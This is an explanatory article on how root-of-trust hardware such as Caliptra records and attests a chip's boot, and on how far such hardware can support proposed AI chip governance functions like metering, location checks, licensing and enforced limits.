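# Root-of-trust attestation and the functions AI chip governance requires

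## What governance proposals ask of AI chips, and what a root of trust is

AI accelerators are chips built to do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Training a leading model can take more than 100,000 of these chips, which very few companies design or manufacture. Since about 2023, AI policy researchers have proposed using the chips themselves to apply rules on AI. A chip might count the computation it performs, prove which country it is in, work only under a licence, or stop when a job exceeds some limit.

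Many data-centre chips already contain security hardware, though engineers designed it for purposes other than AI governance. A root of trust is a small security block inside a chip that records which software the chip started with and signs reports of that record. One such design is Caliptra, an open-source project started by Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia. Many governance proposals assume chips have hardware of this sort, but it is unclear how far that hardware can meet their requirements.

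The case for regulating chips relies on the fact that they are physical objects. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that anyone can copy data and algorithms, while a chip can only be in one place. High-end data-centre AI chips also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them would affect few other chips. Existing rules on computation rely largely on trusting developers to report accurately. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and a US executive order required reports above 10²⁶ until it was revoked in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical means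 of checking the figures developers report.

### Firmware, hashes and signatures

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and manages it while it runs. Manufacturers update it to fix bugs and security holes, but the ability to change it also creates a weakness. Someone who can replace the firmware can change how the chip behaves, including any counting or reporting the firmware was supposed to do. Engineers protect firmware with standard cryptographic tools.

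A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 or 384 bits. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file. Chip engineers call the recorded hash of a piece of firmware a "measurement". The term can be confusing because chip governance also involves measuring amounts of computation, which is unrelated to these hashes.

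A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since. To show whose public key it is, someone already trusted signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to, say, accelerator number 48,213. That signer may need a certificate too, so certificates form a chain, which for a chip usually leads back to its manufacturer.

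A root of trust is the hardware and unchangeable code whose correct behaviour all other security claims about a chip depend on. If the firmware checks the programs that run on the chip, something must check the firmware, and this chain of checks ends at the root of trust, which nothing else checks. Designers try to keep it small because a simple component has fewer places where a flaw could go unnoticed. According to the project page for CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, building this root-of-trust block into a data-centre chip gives the chip an identity, measured boot and attestation.

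### One altered chip, three outcomes

Measured boot, secure boot and attestation are easy to confuse, so an example helps. Suppose the manufacturer's firmware logs how much work an accelerator has done. The data-centre operator doesn't want this log, so it installs altered firmware that doesn't keep one and restarts the chip.

If the chip has only measured boot, the root of trust computes the hash of the altered firmware, stores it where later software cannot overwrite it, and then lets the firmware run. The chip works normally and the operator faces no immediate consequence, but the stored hash is an accurate record of the altered firmware.

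Under secure boot, unchangeable code checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before running it. Any edit to a signed file invalidates the signature, so the chip won't start until the operator restores the official version. All of this can happen without anyone outside the facility knowing.

Attestation lets an outside party check the recorded hash. A regulator's server, for instance, sends the chip a fresh random number, which stops the operator from replaying a genuine report saved last month. The chip signs the number and the hash with a private key that the operator cannot read, then returns the result with its certificate. The server compares the hash with the approved ones and finds no match. The chip keeps running throughout, and whoever reads the report decides on any consequences.

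Real chips often combine all of these, but gaps remain. Secure boot on its own accepts anything the manufacturer has ever signed, so an operator could reinstall an official version from before the log existed. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that chips may need protection against such rollback, usually a monotonic counter, which is a stored number that can only increase. A bigger gap for governance is that these mechanisms cover only the firmware a chip started with. An accelerator with correct firmware gives the same boot report whether it is then used for climate simulations or for a training run that a treaty forbids.

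### The four functions

Proposals differ in their vocabulary, but most of what they ask of chips comes down to metering, location verification, licensing and enforced limits.

Metering means keeping a trustworthy count of the computation a chip has performed. It provides evidence for applying compute thresholds like the EU's. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed that a chip's user be able to prove how much computation a training run took without handing over sensitive data. O'Gara and colleagues call this "compute accounting" and would have the chip sign readings from its own meters.

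Shavit had approached the same policy problem a year earlier without a running count. In that scheme, firmware interrupts the chip at random moments, copies whatever part of the neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) is in memory, and keeps a hash of the copy. The developer must later produce training records that account for those weights, and inspectors examine a random sample of chips for missing logs or tampering. Shavit estimated that it would take some 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. The estimate assumes ten million chips in the world, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the work would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 whom the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employed in 2021. The number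 of inspectors needed would grow roughly in proportion to the number of chips.

Shavit assumes that the chip has standard security features, such as firmware verification, attestation, rollback protection and the ability to sign and encrypt messages. He also assumes that the firmware can interrupt the accelerator, read its memory and run code on its processor. A root of trust covers the security features, but it doesn't need that access to the accelerator's work to record a boot.

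Location verification is meant to help enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence of large-scale diversion to controlled countries. In 2024, Asher Brass and Aarne proposed that servers at known locations send challenges to a chip and time its signed replies. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far the chip can be from the server. Honest owners could also benefit by showing cheaply that they still have the chips they bought.

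Licensing would make a chip's operation depend on permission. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, proposed offline licensing in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, each licence is a signed allowance for a set amount of work, and a chip that has used up its allowance shuts down or slows until its owner obtains another. A smuggled chip would eventually use up its licence. Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed similar "operating licenses", which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically and could withhold from an owner who broke an export agreement or refused a legally required check. Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock features of certain Intel chips, is a commercial precedent.

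Enforced limits are rules that the hardware applies to the work itself, to prevent violations rather than discover them later. Kulp and colleagues suggested a "fixed set", in which chips exchange data at high speed only within a preauthorised group, so that a buyer could run smaller jobs but could not easily assemble a supercomputer for frontier training. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss an adjustable cap on how many chips may connect. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more drastic design, with thousands of small blocks spread across a chip, each checking separately for authorisation. O'Gara and colleagues add that a chip that applies agreed rules locally has less need to send information to a government.

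These four headings differ slightly from those of O'Gara and colleagues, who place metering under "verifiable AI training and inference" and caps on connected chips under "verifiable cluster configuration".

### What each function needs

A governance function may need up to five things from the hardware: a trustworthy input, memory that survives power-off, a way to track time, an authority whose signature the chip recognises, and a means of stopping or slowing work. This breakdown is original analysis, but its parts appear, grouped differently, in O'Gara and colleagues' survey of components and in the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early sketch of a separate processor that would monitor and restrict an accelerator.

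The input is the easiest of these to overlook. A signature proves that a number came from a particular chip and that nobody changed it afterwards. If the number was already wrong when the chip signed it, the signature is still valid. Accelerators have performance counters that count operations, but they exist for debugging, and O'Gara and colleagues note that users can control and reset them.

A tally must also survive a power cut, or the owner could clear it by disconnecting the power. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out with use. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving a rapidly changing count perhaps once an hour, and using a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the latest value when the power fails.

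A chip needs to keep time mainly when its permission to operate should expire. If it has no real-time clock, its owner could stockpile licences and use them all at once. Location checks also depend on timing, but they use the server's clock rather than the chip's.

The engineering for authority is fairly simple. The chip stores a public key where the owner cannot change it. Deciding whose key it should be is harder. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats the episode as an early sign of the backlash that embedded security features can provoke. The *flex HEGs memo* proposes that several parties sign each update jointly, so that no single government could change the rules alone.

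Secure boot can already stop work in an extreme way, by preventing a chip with inauthentic firmware from starting. Halting or slowing a chip halfway through a month of training requires some control over the data path, the circuits that carry a workload's instructions and data.

| Function | Trustworthy input | Memory that survives power-off | Sense of time | Recognised authority | Means of stopping or slowing work |
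|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | Yes: operations or clock cycles | Yes: the running total | Only for totals per day or month | Only if someone may reset the count | No |
| Location verification | Yes: reply times, taken by outside servers | No | Yes, but at the server | No | Only if the chip must lock itself in forbidden places |
| Licensing | Yes: work done under the licence | Yes: allowance left, last licence used | Only if licences expire by date | Yes | Yes |
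| Enforced limits | Yes: connected chips, or features of the job | Yes, if the limit can change | Only if the limit covers a period | Yes, if the limit can change | Yes |

All four functions need a private key that the owner cannot copy, so the table omits it. A root of trust supplies this key. If the owner could copy it, a decoy in a permitted country could answer location checks for a chip somewhere else. Beyond the key, location verification requires little of the chip, while licensing requires nearly everything in the table. Metering does not block anything, but it needs more than a record of the boot because its input comes from the data path, which that record does not cover.

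### How mature the proposals are

Samar Ansari, of the University of Chester, reviewed the literature on compute governance from 2022 to 2026 and sorted its proposals into 20 mechanisms, of which seven are for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari's April 2026 paper rates each mechanism on a four-point scale adapted from engineers' technology readiness levels. Some mechanisms receive two ratings, one for an easy version and one for a hard version.

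| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or production systems exist | Cloud providers' usage records, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Location checks by software timing, chip registries |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering, hardware-enforced licensing, off-switches |
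| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to building it | On-chip networking limits, training runs that need several parties' keys |

None of the deployable mechanisms requires a new function in the chip. Ansari judges them sufficient for domestic regulation, where a government can put legal duties on cloud companies. A treaty between rivals is harder. The paper's main finding is that the mechanisms treaty verification needs most are also the least mature. These are on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training and hardware-embedded enforcement. Physical inspection is an exception, since Ansari also considers it central to a treaty and it is available now.

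Aarne, Fist and Withers sounded more hopeful in January 2024. They wrote that leading chips already had much of the required functionality and that moderate effort could probably close the gaps. They estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to achieve adequate hardware security. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Aarne and colleagues were mostly counting features. They too warned that commercial versions do not typically withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, and many of Ansari's lower ratings are based on that standard. Still, more than two years later, Ansari reported that nobody had fabricated either of the two metering designs he takes as starting points. Ansari estimates a total of six to eight years or more, including about four years for new chips to spread. A few governments could require such features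 because chip manufacturing is concentrated, but in Ansari's pessimistic scenario that concentration might erode by about 2032.

The ratings are one author's reading of published work, as Ansari acknowledges, and chip companies may have made progress they have not disclosed. Each rating also covers a whole mechanism, so the "Requires R&D" rating for metering does not distinguish between a missing counter, missing memory to hold the count, and missing protection against the chip's owner.

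## How Caliptra records a chip's boot and signs a report of it

Caliptra is a convenient example of existing attestation hardware because its specification and source code are public. Chip companies place it inside a larger chip, such as a server processor or an accelerator. According to CHIPS Alliance (2025), the block takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre. It starts up and creates its keys and certificates in under 200 milliseconds, then sits idle until another part of the chip sends it a request.

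Caliptra has two modes. In passive mode, it records what the host chip boots and signs reports of that record. Subsystem mode, introduced with version 2.0 in July 2025, also gives Caliptra some control over which firmware the host chip may run. Passive mode is simpler, and it shows what attestation achieves without the power to block firmware.

### A boot in passive mode

Caliptra and the host chip each have their own ROM (read-only memory), which holds code that the manufacturer builds into the silicon and that nobody can change later. In the main specification from CHIPS Alliance, a passive-mode boot goes as follows:

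1. The power comes on, and both ROMs start running.
2. Caliptra's ROM decrypts the chip's device secret, creates the keys that identify the chip, and signals that it is ready for firmware.
3. The host chip's ROM fetches the first piece of firmware. If the firmware belongs to Caliptra, the host passes it across, and Caliptra's ROM checks its signatures, hashes it and starts it. If the firmware belongs to the host, the host's ROM hashes it and sends the hash to Caliptra before running it.
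4. Each piece of host firmware then does the same for the next piece. It fetches the file, checks it, sends its hash to Caliptra and only then runs it.
5. Once Caliptra's own firmware is running, other parts of the chip can ask it for signed reports.

The order in steps 3 and 4 ensures that Caliptra receives the hash of each piece of firmware before that firmware runs, so malicious firmware cannot keep itself out of the record.

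Early in the boot, before its own firmware is running, Caliptra can hold only eight hashes from the host. If the host chip sends more, the record of its boot would have a gap, so the chip must go without attestation until its next cold reset (a restart from power-off).

### How the keys depend on the firmware

Caliptra follows DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. Each time it boots, a chip that follows DICE computes its keys from a device secret and the hashes of what it booted, so firmware that differs by even one bit produces a different key. A simpler design would store one signing key in the chip and rely on the firmware not to misuse it.

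Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a guide to implementing the standard, gives the general form of each step:

> next secret = KDF(current secret, H(code ‖ configuration ‖ authority ‖ mode ‖ hidden inputs))

H is a hash function, and ‖ means "followed by". KDF is a key derivation function, a one-way calculation that turns a secret and other data into a new secret. At the first step, the current secret is the device secret. The standard's term for each later secret is "compound device identifier", or CDI, although it is a secret rather than a name.

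The code input is a hash of the firmware that is about to run, and the configuration input covers settings that affect security. Authority represents the public keys whose signatures the chip accepts. Mode indicates whether the chip is operating normally or is in another state, such as debugging. Hidden inputs are optional values that influence the key but appear in no certificate, such as a secret that changes when the device gets a new owner.

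Each stage of the boot computes the next stage's secret, then destroys its own or locks it away before handing over control. Suppose an operator installs the altered firmware from the earlier example, which keeps no log of the chip's work. If the chip allows it to run, the altered firmware receives a secret specific to its own hash. It cannot compute the secret that the genuine firmware would have received, because that requires the previous stage's secret. It cannot recover that earlier secret from its own, because the KDF is one-way. The altered firmware can sign any data, but only with a key whose certificate shows the altered hash.

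### From the device secret to a chain of certificates

Caliptra applies this pattern with its own inputs, which CHIPS Alliance sets out in the specification for Caliptra's ROM. The device secret comes from a 512-bit seed stored in encrypted form in fuses, tiny on-chip elements that permanently store a bit once "burned". Caliptra's hardware decrypts the seed only on a cold reset.

The ROM derives the chip's initial device identity (IDevID) from the device secret, then erases the secret from working memory. This step does not use any firmware hash, so the IDevID key pair stays the same for the chip's whole life. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the IDevID in the factory.

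The ROM next mixes in random bits that the owner can burn into the fuses after delivery, producing the local device identity, or LDevID. A thief who copied the device secret in the supply chain could compute the IDevID key but not an LDevID key that depends on bits the owner added later. The fuses have two 16-byte slots for these bits, so an owner can renew the identity at most twice. If the owner skips this step, the LDevID is no stronger than the IDevID.

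Caliptra's own firmware has a small first part, the "first mutable code" (FMC), and a larger runtime part that answers requests. The ROM then produces the FMC alias key by combining the LDevID secret with the hash of the FMC and several settings, including whether debug access is open and whose keys approved the firmware. The FMC does the same with the hash of the runtime firmware to produce the runtime alias key.

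Each private key signs the certificate for the key after it. The ROM erases the IDevID and LDevID private keys as soon as they have done this, so an attacker who later takes over the runtime firmware cannot steal them. The certificates form this chain:

| Key | What goes in besides the previous secret | Who signs its certificate | What a verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDevID | A fixed label | The manufacturer | The key belongs to a particular genuine chip |
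| LDevID | The owner's random bits, if any | The IDevID key | The renewed identity belongs to the same chip |
| FMC alias | Hash of the FMC, debug state, approved signing keys | The LDevID key | Which FMC the chip started, and under what settings |
| Runtime alias | Hash of the runtime firmware | The FMC alias key | Which runtime firmware is running |
| Leaf key | Hashes from the host chip and Caliptra's update history | The runtime alias key | What the host chip reported booting |

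Engineers sometimes need to put a chip in debug mode, which gives them deep access to its internals. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, the hardware clears all device secrets when the chip enters this mode and uses fixed test values instead. The chip can still compute keys, but they cannot be traced to the manufacturer's certificate.

### Signing for other parts of the chip

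The leaf keys at the end of the chain come from the DICE Protection Environment (DPE), a service in Caliptra's runtime firmware. A large chip contains other small processors that may have to prove what they are running. A server might query one of them using SPDM, a standard protocol that hardware components use to authenticate each other. The processor can pass the message to the DPE to sign, so it doesn't need its own root of trust to reply.

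According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1*, the DPE arranges the hashes it receives into a tree with room for 32 active entries. When asked to sign a message, the DPE gathers the entries on the path from the requester's entry up to the root. It mixes them with the runtime firmware's secret, derives a key pair from the result, signs the message and erases the private key.

The leaf certificate lists the same entries. If one of them changes, the next leaf key also changes and no longer matches the old certificate. A new signature is therefore evidence that the hashes in the certificate are still current. The scheme would fail if a hash could be left out of the key calculation unnoticed. Checking for this was one of the goals when the security company NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra.

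### The measurement registers

Caliptra also keeps hashes in 32 hardware registers of 384 bits each. Firmware cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only "extend" the register with a new measurement:

> new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ measurement)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function with a 384-bit output. Registers start at zero after a cold reset, so the first entry, A, produces SHA-384(0 ‖ A). Caliptra hashes each later entry together with the previous result. To hide an entry, an attacker would need to find a further input that brings the register to the value it would have had without that entry, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

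| Register | Kind of record | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Current | Caliptra's FMC and boot settings |
| 1 | Cumulative | History of the same items |
| 2 | Current | Caliptra's runtime firmware and its manifest (a signed list of contents) |
| 3 | Cumulative | History of the same items |
| 4–30 | Depends on use | Values added on request while the runtime firmware is running |
| 31 | Cumulative | Hashes that the host chip sends during boot and afterwards |

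A current register describes only the latest state. For example, the ROM clears register 0 on each cold reset and each firmware update before adding the new values. A cumulative register keeps the effect of every entry since the last cold reset.

Both kinds are needed because data centres update firmware without restarting the machine. CHIPS Alliance calls this a "hitless" update. It replaces Caliptra's runtime firmware while the host chip keeps running, and it resets only Caliptra's processor core, leaving the registers intact.

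Imagine two chips that both booted version A and now run version C. One went straight from A to C, while the other spent a week on version B in between. Records of the boot version and the current version would be identical for both chips. If somebody later discovered a security hole in B, the owner couldn't tell which chip had been exposed. The cumulative registers do differ. In simplified form, leaving out the manifests, they contain:

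> A, then C: SHA-384(SHA-384(0 ‖ A) ‖ C)
>
> A, then B, then C: SHA-384(SHA-384(SHA-384(0 ‖ A) ‖ B) ‖ C)

A verifier can't recover the sequence of versions from the final hash, so it also needs a log of the entries. It replays the log by extending a simulated register one entry at a time, then compares the result with the value in the real register. The two values won't match if someone has deleted, added or reordered an entry, so the log needs no protection and can sit in ordinary storage. Caliptra's internal log does not survive an update, so CHIPS Alliance advises anyone who wants to verify the history to save a copy beforehand. An operator who has lost the log can no longer show that the history is clean.

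Caliptra keeps similar histories for other components of the host chip, which may restart independently. Each has a reboot counter. In an example from CHIPS Alliance, a component boots firmware A, restarts once, receives an update to firmware B and then restarts twice more. The counter goes from 0 to 4. The verifier needs only two log entries, A at count 0 and B at count 2, to work out that the component loaded A, A, B, B and B, and to compute the expected hash. The counter counts resets and does not measure how much the component computed between them.

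### Checking that version B has not run

The same specification works through a complete check. Versions A and C of Caliptra's firmware are presumably good, and version B is known to be bad. Someone at a distance wants to confirm that a particular chip has not run B since its last cold reset. This remote verifier sends a random number, and software on the host passes it to the DPE for signing. Six pieces of evidence come back:

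| Evidence | What it proves |
|---|---|
| 1. Certificates that vouch for the LDevID key | The reply comes from a chip the verifier recognises |
| 2. Certificate for the FMC alias key, signed with the LDevID key | Which FMC the chip started, and its security settings |
| 3. Certificate for the runtime alias key, signed with the FMC alias key | Which runtime version is running now |
| 4. Certificate for the leaf key, signed with the runtime alias key | The value of register 3, and the hashes from the host chip |
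| 5. The log | Which versions, in which order, produced the value in register 3 |
| 6. The random number, signed with the leaf key | The evidence is fresh |

The verifier has to check these roughly in order, because it can believe each one only if the earlier ones are true. For example, the runtime firmware copies the value of register 3 into the leaf certificate, and bad firmware could copy it wrongly. So the verifier first establishes that the chip is genuine, then that its FMC is a good version, since the FMC attests to the runtime firmware. If the next certificate shows that B is running now, the check ends there. If it shows A or C, the verifier can trust the copy of register 3 and compare it with the log.

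An operator who ran B for a while and then switched to C is harder to catch. While B ran, it could tamper with the host's hashes, which Caliptra keeps in ordinary memory. But it couldn't remove its own hash from register 3, which the FMC had extended with that hash before B started. It also couldn't change how C would behave, because C starts from its own verified file and treats any data left in memory as potentially malicious. C therefore reports register 3 accurately. An accurate log includes an entry for B. If the operator deletes that entry, replaying the log gives the value for A followed by C, which doesn't match the register.

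The verifier looks at the host chip's hashes only after ruling out B, since B might have falsified them. It then uses the signed random number to rule out an old recording. The DPE lets a leaf key sign only while the hashes in its certificate match the chip's present state, so a signature on a new random number shows that the whole set is current.

For the first piece of evidence, the verifier may accept a certificate from the manufacturer or one in which the chip's owner vouches for the IDevID or LDevID key. The owner's certificate works well for a cloud company checking its own machines. A regulator checking that company would want the manufacturer's certificate, because the owner's signature proves only what the owner is willing to vouch for.

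A requester can also supply a random number and receive a more direct report, which lists all 32 register values and their reset counters. Caliptra signs the register values and the random number with the FMC alias key. The requester still needs a log to interpret the cumulative values.

### What the report leaves out

Like any boot report, this evidence covers code and configuration, not the work the chip does afterwards. This limit follows from Caliptra's intended role. CHIPS Alliance classes all its uses as control-plane services, which help to power on a system or start a task. The specification does not require data-path capabilities such as encrypting traffic at the full speed of the chip's connections. The host communicates with Caliptra through a mailbox, a 128-kibibyte buffer that handles one request at a time. This is enough for hashes and signatures, but the instructions and data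 of an AI workload do not go through it.

A chip designer could bridge this gap by having the host's firmware take a reading of the work done. The firmware could then extend one of registers 4 to 30 with the reading, since these registers accept values on request. The reading itself would be sent in a log, and Caliptra's signature would protect it from then on but could not correct a reading that was wrong from the start.

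Boot measurements have the same weakness. Caliptra checks and hashes its own firmware, but it has to accept the measurements the host sends for everything else. The specification's list of threats includes a host that sends manipulated measurements and an attacker who alters them in transit, but the countermeasures column is blank for both.

The risk of a false hash varies during the boot. The host's ROM cannot change, so a verifier who trusts the manufacturer's design can trust the first hash that the ROM sends. Each later hash depends on the firmware before it. An attacker who exploits a flaw to take over one piece of firmware can send false hashes for everything that follows. The flawed firmware's own hash stays in the record because it arrived before the firmware ran, so a verifier who knows about the flaw can disregard the later hashes. The verifier has no such warning if the flaw is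 undiscovered, or if the manufacturer never arranged to measure a component, because that component doesn't appear in the report.

The record is also lost in a cold reset, which preserves only what is in the fuses. An operator could run version B for a month, switch the machine off, boot version A and then pass the check with a truthful report, because the report covers only what has run since power-on. A verifier can narrow this gap by sending challenges often, since a chip cannot produce a clean report while B is running. Each fuse bit can change only once, so fuses suit keys and version numbers better than a running total that changes all day.

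### Who acts on a bad report

Passing or failing the version B check has no effect on the chip. RFC 9334, the Internet Engineering Task Force's 2023 document on the general architecture of remote attestation, separates the roles involved. The *attester* is the device that produces evidence about itself, here the chip with Caliptra inside. The *verifier* judges the evidence by comparing it with approved hashes and the manufacturer's certificates. The *relying party* uses that judgement to decide whether to do something for the device, such as send it data or let it join a network.

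The verifier and relying party may be the same organisation or separate ones. A chip maker could run a verification service, because it knows which firmware hashes are genuine, and a government agency could act on the results without handling the raw evidence. Under RFC 9334, the device can either send its evidence to the relying party, which asks the verifier to check it, or get a signed result from the verifier and present it to the relying party like a passport.

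In passive mode, Caliptra acts only as an attester. CHIPS Alliance states that the 1.x versions cannot enforce anything about the host firmware's measurements and leaves it to the host to act on them. A chip can also boot with attestation disabled. If Caliptra's firmware fails to load and the host has to start anyway, the host can send a command that replaces Caliptra's current secret with zeroes. The chip then continues to boot so that engineers can diagnose the problem. Its reports fail the certificate check until the next cold reset, but this affects only those who request a report and require it to be valid.

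A relying party can withhold something from the host. In an example from the main specification, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip found in many computers, holds a secret such as a key that decrypts stored data. The TPM releases the secret only if the host can sign with a particular DPE leaf key. Leaf keys depend on the history of the firmware, so a host with an unexpected history cannot retrieve its secret.

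The condition is strict enough that an honest owner can fail it. Suppose a processor boots microcode A (low-level firmware inside the processor), then updates to B and C without a restart. After the next power cycle it boots C directly. It is running the same code as before, but its history is now only C, so its leaf key is different and the TPM does not release the secret. To avoid this, the host can use the DPE to predict the new key before the power cycle and reseal the secret under it. Caliptra derives the keys and signs with them, and the TPM enforces the condition.

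A governance scheme could use the same arrangement over a network. The developer of an AI model might send the decryption key for its weights only to accelerators with an acceptable report. A cloud customer could refuse to upload private data to a machine that fails the check. These measures work because the operator wants something the relying party has. They are less effective once the operator has it, because the relying party cannot take back a key that the operator has already copied, even if a later report is bad.

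An operator that trains its own model, on its own data and its own chips, may need nothing from a relying party. It could ignore every challenge, and a chip in passive mode would keep working. A regulator would then need other leverage, such as fining the operator or blocking its next purchase of chips.

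## What Caliptra can block: firmware approval and key release

Every version of Caliptra blocks unapproved copies of its own firmware. According to the runtime firmware specification from CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra 1.x "is not capable of providing any enforcement of measurements" for the host chip's firmware. Version 2.0 can block the host chip's firmware, and version 2.1 can withhold the keys to stored data.

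| Version and mode | Host chip's firmware | Stored data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.1 | Checks signatures when the host asks | No control |
| 1.2 | Also checks hashes against a signed list, and the host decides what to do | No control |
| 2.0, subsystem mode | Keeps the chip's control processor from starting unapproved firmware, and signals approval to other parts | No control |
| 2.1, subsystem mode | As in 2.0, with support for encrypted firmware | Can release keys to a drive's encryption engine |

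Caliptra's own firmware faces the strictest check. The ROM requires valid signatures from both the manufacturer and the chip's owner. It also rejects firmware whose security version number is below a minimum stored in fuses, even if both signatures are valid. The minimum is a counter that can only increase. In the main specification, CHIPS Alliance requires the counter to be able to reach at least 64 and expects manufacturers to use it sparingly. A fuse can disable the version check on chips that rely on another component to prevent rollback.

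### An answer the host may ignore

Caliptra 1.0 could check a firmware signature at a host chip's request and report whether it was valid, but the chip's designer had to build everything that loaded the firmware and acted on the result. In version 1.2, CHIPS Alliance added a way to check firmware against an approved list, which is a signed manifest with the hashes of up to 127 pieces of firmware.

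The host sends Caliptra the manifest with the SET_AUTH_MANIFEST command. Caliptra checks the signatures and stores the list if they are valid. Before running a piece of firmware, the host uses the AUTHORIZE_AND_STASH command to request authorisation for it. Caliptra looks for the firmware's hash in the list and returns a code for "authorised", "not authorised" or "hash mismatch". By default it also stores the hash as a measurement, so that the firmware appears in later attestation reports.

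In the earlier example of altered firmware that keeps no log, the firmware's hash is not in the manifest, so Caliptra returns a refusal. The firmware is blocked only if the designer wrote the host's boot code to stop at a refusal. Otherwise, it runs as it would on a chip without the manifest. CHIPS Alliance makes both supplying a manifest and enforcing the result optional for the host.

As with boot measurements, compromised boot code could send a false hash, because in the simplest form of the command the host computes the hash. Under the version 2.0.1 specification, Caliptra's hardware can instead read the firmware from memory and compute the hash.

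Designers can use the manifest as the chip's main check on its firmware or as a supplement to the signature checks that the chip already performs with its own keys. In the second case, someone who steals the chip maker's ordinary signing key still cannot produce firmware that passes both checks.

### Who controls the approved list

The manifest has its own signing keys. According to CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest*, the keys that sign Caliptra's firmware endorse the manifest keys, which then sign the list of hashes. This lets a company keep the firmware keys, which are its most important, in storage while it issues new lists.

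The owner must always sign the manifest. The manufacturer can require its own signature as well. If it waives that requirement, it "releases ownership of enforcing any specific FW in execution", according to CHIPS Alliance.

That choice matters for governance because the owner may be the operator that a rule is meant to constrain. If the manufacturer waives its signature, the operator alone decides which host firmware is acceptable and can add the altered version to the list. Otherwise, the operator needs the manufacturer's agreement to add anything. The owner also doesn't have to be someone a regulator has vetted. Unless the fuses already hold a hash of the owner's public key, Caliptra takes that key from the firmware file it receives at boot, so whoever supplies the file can act as the owner.

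The double signature also limits the manufacturer. Suppose a new law requires chips to run firmware that keeps a usage log. The manufacturer can sign a manifest that lists the new firmware, but the owner must sign it too, and an owner who prefers the old firmware can keep using the old manifest. To prevent this, someone has to raise the minimum manifest version in the chip's fuses. CHIPS Alliance provides a fuse field for that minimum but lets each chip designer decide who may change fuses after the chip leaves the factory.

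### What subsystem mode adds

Subsystem mode gives Caliptra a more active role by combining it with other components. The most important is the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), a small processor that runs the chip maker's start-up and management firmware. The subsystem also includes controllers for the fuses and the chip's life-cycle state, and a serial link that delivers firmware.

The fullest account of this mode is in the 2.1 edition of the main specification, which is still a draft, numbered 0.1, with reminders to add missing diagrams and update the fuse table. The fuse field for manifest versions, the boot sequence below and the live-update sequence after it all come from this draft. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.1* is numbered 1.0 and describes the same control bit, so the basic mechanism looks more settled than the details.

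In the draft, the boot runs roughly as follows:

1. The power comes on, and the ROMs of Caliptra and the MCU start running.
2. A management controller on the server's circuit board sends Caliptra's firmware over the serial link. Caliptra's ROM checks it and starts it.
3. The manifest arrives next. Caliptra checks its signatures and records a measurement of it.
4. The MCU's firmware arrives. Caliptra writes it into a block of memory that the hardware keeps closed to the MCU for now.
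5. Caliptra hashes the contents of that memory and compares the result with the manifest.
6. If the hashes match, Caliptra sets the MCU's "GO bit", a single bit in a hardware register. Setting the bit also raises a signal on a wire.
7. The MCU starts its firmware, fetches the firmware for the rest of the chip and asks Caliptra to approve each piece. Each approval sets another GO bit.

Step 4 prevents anyone from using the MCU to swap in a different version of the firmware after the check, because Caliptra hashes the firmware in the memory from which the MCU will run it, and the MCU cannot yet access that memory.

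If the operator's altered file is the MCU's own firmware, its hash fails in step 5, the GO bit stays at zero and the MCU does not start it. This happens without a regulator having to request a report or a relying party having to withhold anything.

A hardware block beside the MCU enforces this result. In CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification*, the MCU's ROM waits until the GO bit shows that the firmware is ready, then requests a reset of the MCU. In the 2.1 runtime specification's process for encrypted firmware, the block releases the MCU from that reset only once the GO bit is set.

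### Turning the signal into a barrier

Large chips contain many small processors, for example to manage power or schedule work, and their firmware arrives in step 7. The MCU can check whether Caliptra has approved a piece of firmware by reading the reply to its command, reading the register or using the wire. The first two methods depend on the MCU's firmware to read the result and act on it. A designer can instead connect the wire to a circuit that prevents a processor from executing instructions from its memory until the signal arrives, so faulty MCU firmware could not override a refusal.

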